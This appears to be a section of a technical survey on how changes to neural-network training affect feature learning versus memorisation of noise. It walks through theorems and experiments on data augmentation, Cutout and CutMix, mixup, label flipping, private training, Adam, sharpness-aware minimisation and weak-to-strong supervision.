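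## Can changes to training make the network learn more features and memorise less?

Averaging and distillation combine what several networks have learned. Other methods change how a single network trains, which tests the mechanism more directly. In the patch models, how fast a filter learns a feature or memorises one example's noise depends on how common and how strong the pattern is, the slope of the activation function, and the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If this account is right, changing any of these quantities should change what the network learns.

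Theorems show that some changes to training limit memorisation, while others make the network learn more features but memorise at least as much as before. Most of the proofs depend on special properties of the data.

### Making rare features more common

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation works partly by changing which features are easy to learn. If most cows in a training set face right, a network may learn what right-facing cows look like and memorise the few that face left. Adding mirror images makes the two kinds equally common. Augmentation can also weaken a misleading feature. Most pictures of cows contain grass, so a network may learn grass and memorise the cows in deserts. Blurring a black-and-white picture removes much of the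 grass's texture but leaves the cow's shape.

In the model of Shen and colleagues, each example contains one of K features, some of which are rare, and one patch of strong noise. The augmentation consists of K − 1 transformations that turn each feature into another, so that all features become equally common. With 1,000 examples and ten features, a feature that occurs in 1% of the examples appears ten times. Augmentation expands the dataset to 10,000 examples, and the feature appears in 1,000 of them. Its growth rate relative to the noise of a single example therefore rises a hundredfold. Shen and colleagues show that the network learns all K features with augmentation, whereas without it the network learns only the frequent ones and fits the remaining examples through their noise.

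The transformations also have to scramble the noise, so that each copy's noise patch behaves like a new one. If the noise stayed the same in all ten copies, the gain in this example would be only tenfold. The transformations must also turn one useful feature into another, which is a stricter requirement. Mirroring an image turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no standard transformation turns a wheel into a headlight. The proof also compares the two networks after the same fixed number of training steps.

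In one experiment, Shen and colleagues shifted a misleading feature by up to two pixels in each pass through the training set and left the rest of every picture unchanged. Test performance improved significantly. The network can't have gained from seeing the real objects in new positions, so the shift must have helped by making the misleading feature harder to learn.

### Erasing and replacing patches

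Cutout blanks out a random part of each training picture. CutMix instead fills that part with the matching part of another picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) compared both methods with ordinary training. In their data, each example has one feature patch, one patch of strong noise and at least six patches of weak noise. Features differ only in how often they occur, and Oh and Yun assume that the features' growth rates are far from those of both kinds of noise.

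| Feature | Growth rate | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | faster than strong noise | learned | learned | learned |
| Rare | between strong and weak noise | missed | learned | learned |
| Extremely rare | slower than weak noise | missed | missed | learned |
| Test error for shares of 80%, 15% and 5% | | 10% | 2.5% | close to 0 |

The test error is half the share of examples whose feature the network has not learned, because its predictions on those are right only half the time. In ordinary training, the network soon fits the examples with rare features through their strong noise, so it does not learn those features even if training runs for a very long, though bounded, time.

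Cutout removes the strong noise from some of the copies. If it blanks two of eight patches, about 21% of the copies lose the strong noise but keep the feature. In these copies, only weak noise competes with a rare feature, so the network learns the feature. If the feature were extremely rare, the network would memorise the weak noise instead, and Cutout can't remove all of that noise because it blanks fewer than half of the patches.

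But Cutout doesn't reduce memorisation. Oh and Yun prove that the network eventually fits every altered copy, including those in which Cutout has blanked the feature patch. The network can fit those copies only by memorising their noise.

CutMix requires even more memorisation. Suppose a cat picture has eight patches, only one of which contains a feature, and CutMix pastes the wheel patch of a car over that one. The mixed label is one eighth car and seven eighths cat. A network that relied only on features would classify the picture as a car. To match the label, the network has to recognise the seven remaining patches as parts of that particular cat picture, although they contain only noise. Oh and Yun prove that, at the minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of every training example in a class contributes equally to the score, whether it holds a common feature, an extremely rare feature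 or noise.

The network learns all the features because it has to learn everything. In high dimensions, the memorised noise hardly affects new examples, as in the benign cases described earlier, so the feature patch determines the prediction. Oh and Yun warn that memorising noise could reduce CutMix's performance on real data. Their guarantee for CutMix also holds only at some step where training has almost converged, whereas the results for the other two methods hold at every later step up to the limit.

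In simulations with 300 examples, 2,000 dimensions and three patches, each method learned the features that the theorems predict. But the growth rates were not in the assumed order. A rare feature occurred in about 22 examples per class, while the squared length of a weak noise patch was about 45, so the weak noise should have grown faster than the rare feature. Cutout's advantage may therefore not require rates as widely separated as assumed.

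On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 95.16% test accuracy with ordinary training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. Oh and Yun also trained networks on a tenth of the training images, tested them on the rest, and rated the misclassified images with a published score that is lower for harder images. The average score was 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. Oh and Yun take this as a sign that Cutout and CutMix help with rarer features. But any method that reduces errors is likely to correct the easier images first, so such small differences are weak evidence.

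### Blending pairs of examples

Mixup blends two whole pictures and their labels. Chidambaram and colleagues analyse midpoint mixup, in which both pictures always have a weight of one half. They prove that the network then learns both features of every class, whereas with ordinary training it learns only one for almost every class.

A linear model shows why. Suppose that, in every picture, the strengths of the two features of its class add up to 1. A car has wheels with strength 0.9 and headlights with strength 0.1, and a cat has ears with strength 0.2 and eyes with strength 0.8. If the model has an alignment of 10 with wheels and ears but none with headlights and eyes, an equal blend of the two pictures scores 4.5 for car and 1 for cat. The model gives "car" a probability of 97%, although the label is half car and half cat. If it has an alignment of 10 with all four features, both scores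 are 5 and it gives each class a probability of 50%, which matches the label.

Midpoint mixup keeps the error from vanishing while the model has learned one feature less well than the other. In the linear model, if the alignment with one feature exceeds the alignment with the other by at least log k, where k is the number of classes, the gradient towards the weaker feature is at least of order 1/k². In ordinary training, this gradient can become far smaller as the gap widens.

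This argument requires the strengths of the two features to vary between pictures but always add up to the same total. If wheels and headlights varied independently, equal alignments would no longer give every blend a score of exactly half and half. The argument also applies only when pictures are blended with equal weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if the weights vary, a linear model with equal alignments can't reach the lowest possible mixup loss, although they still expect training to learn the features almost equally.

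The theorem doesn't cover memorisation, because the data contain no Gaussian noise and no single-view examples. It also doesn't imply better accuracy on new data of the same kind, since one feature per class is enough to classify them. Midpoint mixup has an advantage only if new data lack a feature that the training data contained.

Chidambaram and colleagues created this situation by attaching a second picture to each training picture as additional colour channels. For each class, the second picture always came from the same other class, so it also revealed the label. They multiplied the original picture by a random number between 0 and 1 and the attached picture by 1 minus that number, so the two strengths had a fixed sum, as the theorem requires. In the test set, the attached picture was blank. The table shows the test error of a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs.

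| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.55% | 27.77% | 69.28% |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84% | 22.29% | 53.61% |
| Mixup with random weights | 9.66% | 18.52% | 53.42% |

Midpoint mixup helped most on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes and so is closest to the theorem's setting. But the version with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover, did at least as well on every dataset, so the explanation based on exact midpoints is incomplete.

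### Flipping labels during training

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a method that limits memorisation directly in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*. At every training step, each label has a small chance of being flipped to the opposite one for that step only. Because the flips change from step to step, they don't give the network something fixed to memorise, as permanently wrong labels do.

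Suppose the chance of a label flip is 10%. A training step raises an example's noise coefficient in proportion to 1 − p when the label is correct, and lowers it in proportion to p when the label is flipped. Early in training, p is about one half, so the coefficient grows because rises are nine times as frequent as falls. At p = 0.9, each fall is nine times as large as a rise, so the two effects balance. The noise coefficient therefore levels off at a constant size, and the training loss never approaches zero.

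The same balance applies to the signal on average, so this calculation alone doesn't explain why the signal coefficient keeps growing. The proof also relies on flips on different examples largely cancelling in the signal's update, while each noise coefficient depends on the flips of a single example. This difference probably matters because, with the activation power q = 2 used here, each coefficient changes by a percentage of its size. Nine rises of 1% followed by a fall of 9% leave a net loss of about 0.5%. Such losses would hold the noise coefficients slightly below the balance point, where the average effect on the signal is still positive.

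The theorem applies to the two-patch model when the SNR is below the threshold given earlier for q = 2, about 1/√n, and the dimension d is at least of order n². The chance of a flip must be above about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of filters per class, and below a small constant. Random flips then reduce the test error from at least 24% to at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. This improvement requires longer training, because learning the signal takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps as memorising the noise.

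Huang and colleagues simulated 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions with an SNR of 0.09 and a 10% chance of a flip. Ordinary training reached almost zero training loss but did poorly on the test set. With flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Here d/n² is only 0.05, so the bound on the test error gives no useful guarantee, but the outcome still matched the prediction.

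They also trained a VGG-16 network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with added fine-grained noise. Flipping 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy at every noise level, and raised it more when there was more noise. The added noise carries no information about the class, either here or in the two-patch model. If rare examples were useful, preventing the network from fitting them could reduce accuracy, as private training does on long-tailed data.

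### Adding noise to the weights

Private training adds Gaussian noise to every update. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* uses the two-patch model with the smoothed ReLU to show how this can help the network learn the signal. In ordinary training, if the noise in the data is much longer than the signal, the network memorises that noise before its alignment with the signal reaches the activation threshold ϱ.

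The added noise moves the weights at random. After t steps, it has changed a filter's response to the signal by about ησ_n‖μ‖√t, where η is the step size and σ_n is the standard deviation of the added noise. This soon pushes some filter's response past the threshold, where the slope is 1. The same happens to the responses to the noise patches, so they lose their advantage from accelerating growth. The response to the signal can then keep pace with them if n·SNR² is large enough, even where n·SNR^q is too small.

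The method is therefore guaranteed to help only when the noise is between n^(1/q) and √n times as long as the signal, ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1,000 examples and q = 3, that is between 10 and 32 times. Ordinary training already works below this range, and the theorem gives no guarantee for private training above it. Within the range, ordinary training has a test error of at least 11% and private training has a test error of at most 1%, under further conditions on the starting weights, step size and dimension.

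The 1% bound also requires training to stop after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps, because the added noise keeps accumulating. The simulations used 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions.

| Length of noise relative to signal | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

These test accuracies fit the window for q = 3, but the theorems are far from covering such small dimensions. The theorems also state separate conditions for the two methods. With ten filters per class, 1,000 examples and noise 20 times as long as the signal, a patch would need about 10³⁴ dimensions for both theorems to apply to the same network with the same step size.

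The privacy guarantee can also be weak. It is ε = C·m³/(n²·SNR⁴)·log(2/δ), where C is an unspecified constant and δ is the small additive term in the definition of differential privacy. With the same sizes and δ = 0.01, ε is about 850C. The paper also cites an analysis by Ding and colleagues in which private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training. Added noise is therefore not a general remedy for memorisation.

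### Changing the optimiser

Adam is a widely used alternative to gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) proved that a patch network trained with Adam can memorise data from which gradient descent would learn the feature.

Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size, so early in training every weight with a consistent gradient moves by about the same amount, however small the gradient is. A pattern's growth rate depends on its squared length under gradient descent, but on the sum of the absolute values of its entries under Adam. Suppose the feature is a single entry of 1, and the noise has 100 nonzero entries with a standard deviation of 0.05.

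| | Feature | Noise of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | about 4 |

The feature grows faster than the noise under gradient descent, but slower under Adam. Adam also removes the advantage that the feature has from occurring in every example. With n training examples, gradient descent gives the noise of one example a weight of only 1/n. Adam cancels this factor when it divides each gradient entry by its recent magnitude, because the noise of different examples almost never falls on the same entries.

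In the theorem, gradient descent and Adam both reach zero training error, but test error is close to zero with gradient descent and close to 50% or higher with Adam. Each noise patch also contains a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign, so when Adam fits the noise patches, the network learns the feature in reverse. A small penalty on large weights doesn't change this result. In a linear model, by contrast, such a penalty leaves only one best solution, which both methods find.

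The result depends on the noise having more nonzero entries than the feature, while nearly all of its entries are still zero. In the theorem, the number of nonzero noise entries is of order √d/n², so 100 examples with 100 nonzero noise entries each would need about 10¹² dimensions. If the feature in the table were spread evenly over 100 entries without changing its length, its absolute values would add up to 10, more than those of the noise. Zou and colleagues say their analysis extends to denser features and noise. They also show that the first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 look noisier with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the training set. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't measure memorisation.

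Sharpness-aware minimisation changes how the optimiser computes each update. It moves the weights slightly towards higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Huang and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed this method in the two-patch model and found that it prevents the network from memorising noise early in training, allowing it to learn the signal at signal-to-noise ratios where stochastic gradient descent fails. The proof requires the signal to have a minimum length, which random label flips don't require. Each step also needs two gradient computations instead of one.

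### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A network can also learn a feature from labels produced by a model that hasn't learned it. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model surpasses its supervisor, and it matters if people have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this with a linear model as the supervisor and a two-layer ReLU network as the student.

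Each example has two signal patches and one noise patch. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class. A hard signal appears equally often as ν and −ν within the same class, so a linear model can't use it. Some examples have two easy signals, some have two hard ones, and some have one of each. The linear model labels almost all examples with an easy signal correctly, but it is right only about half the time on those with two hard signals. If those examples make up 30% of the data, its error is about 15%.

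The student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both easy and hard signals. The linear model labels these examples correctly because of the easy signal, and the student's ReLU filters can respond to ν and −ν separately. In the distillation described earlier, the student learns a missing feature from the teacher's probabilities, whereas here it receives only hard labels and the teacher has learned none of the hard signals.

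This wouldn't work in the multi-view model, because the network would learn the easy signal first and then receive almost no gradient from examples that contain both the easy signal and a hard one. The student here has an ordinary ReLU, which lets several signals grow together. When data are scarce, it also fits all the examples mainly through their noise, so 1 − p shrinks at a similar rate for all of them, and the hard signals keep contributing.

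Whether the student surpasses the linear model then depends on the ratio

n·b²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d),

where b is the share of examples with both kinds of signal. This is Kou and colleagues' condition for the hard signal, with n replaced by n·b². Halving the share of such examples therefore quadruples the number of examples required. Above one constant, the student's test error is close to zero. Below another, it is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only examples. The theorem requires examples with both kinds of signal to be much more common than hard-only ones.

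With more data, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that, at an early stage, it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the linear model labelled wrongly. They don't prove what happens later, but in simulations the student then fitted the wrong labels and lost accuracy. While the student predicts the true labels, hard-only examples with wrong labels have a large 1 − p, so training on them can make it unlearn the hard signals.

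The simulations used 2,000 dimensions, with both kinds of signal in 30% of the examples and only hard signals in another 30%. The linear model was 85.1% accurate.

| Training examples | n·b²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | close to the linear model's |
| 2,000 | 14 | above the linear model's |
| 20,000 | 135 | almost perfect early, then falling |

The results agree with the theory even though the two shares were equal, which the theorem doesn't allow.

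Oh and colleagues also modified MNIST by dimming the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, surrounding every digit with noise, and joining pairs of digits that were both even or both odd. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. A small fully connected network supplied the labels for a larger convolutional network. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Examples for the student | Weaker network | Student |
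|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% |

The student's advantage rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train until they fit the labels. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs, as large as most of the differences, so the experiment only weakly supports this pattern.
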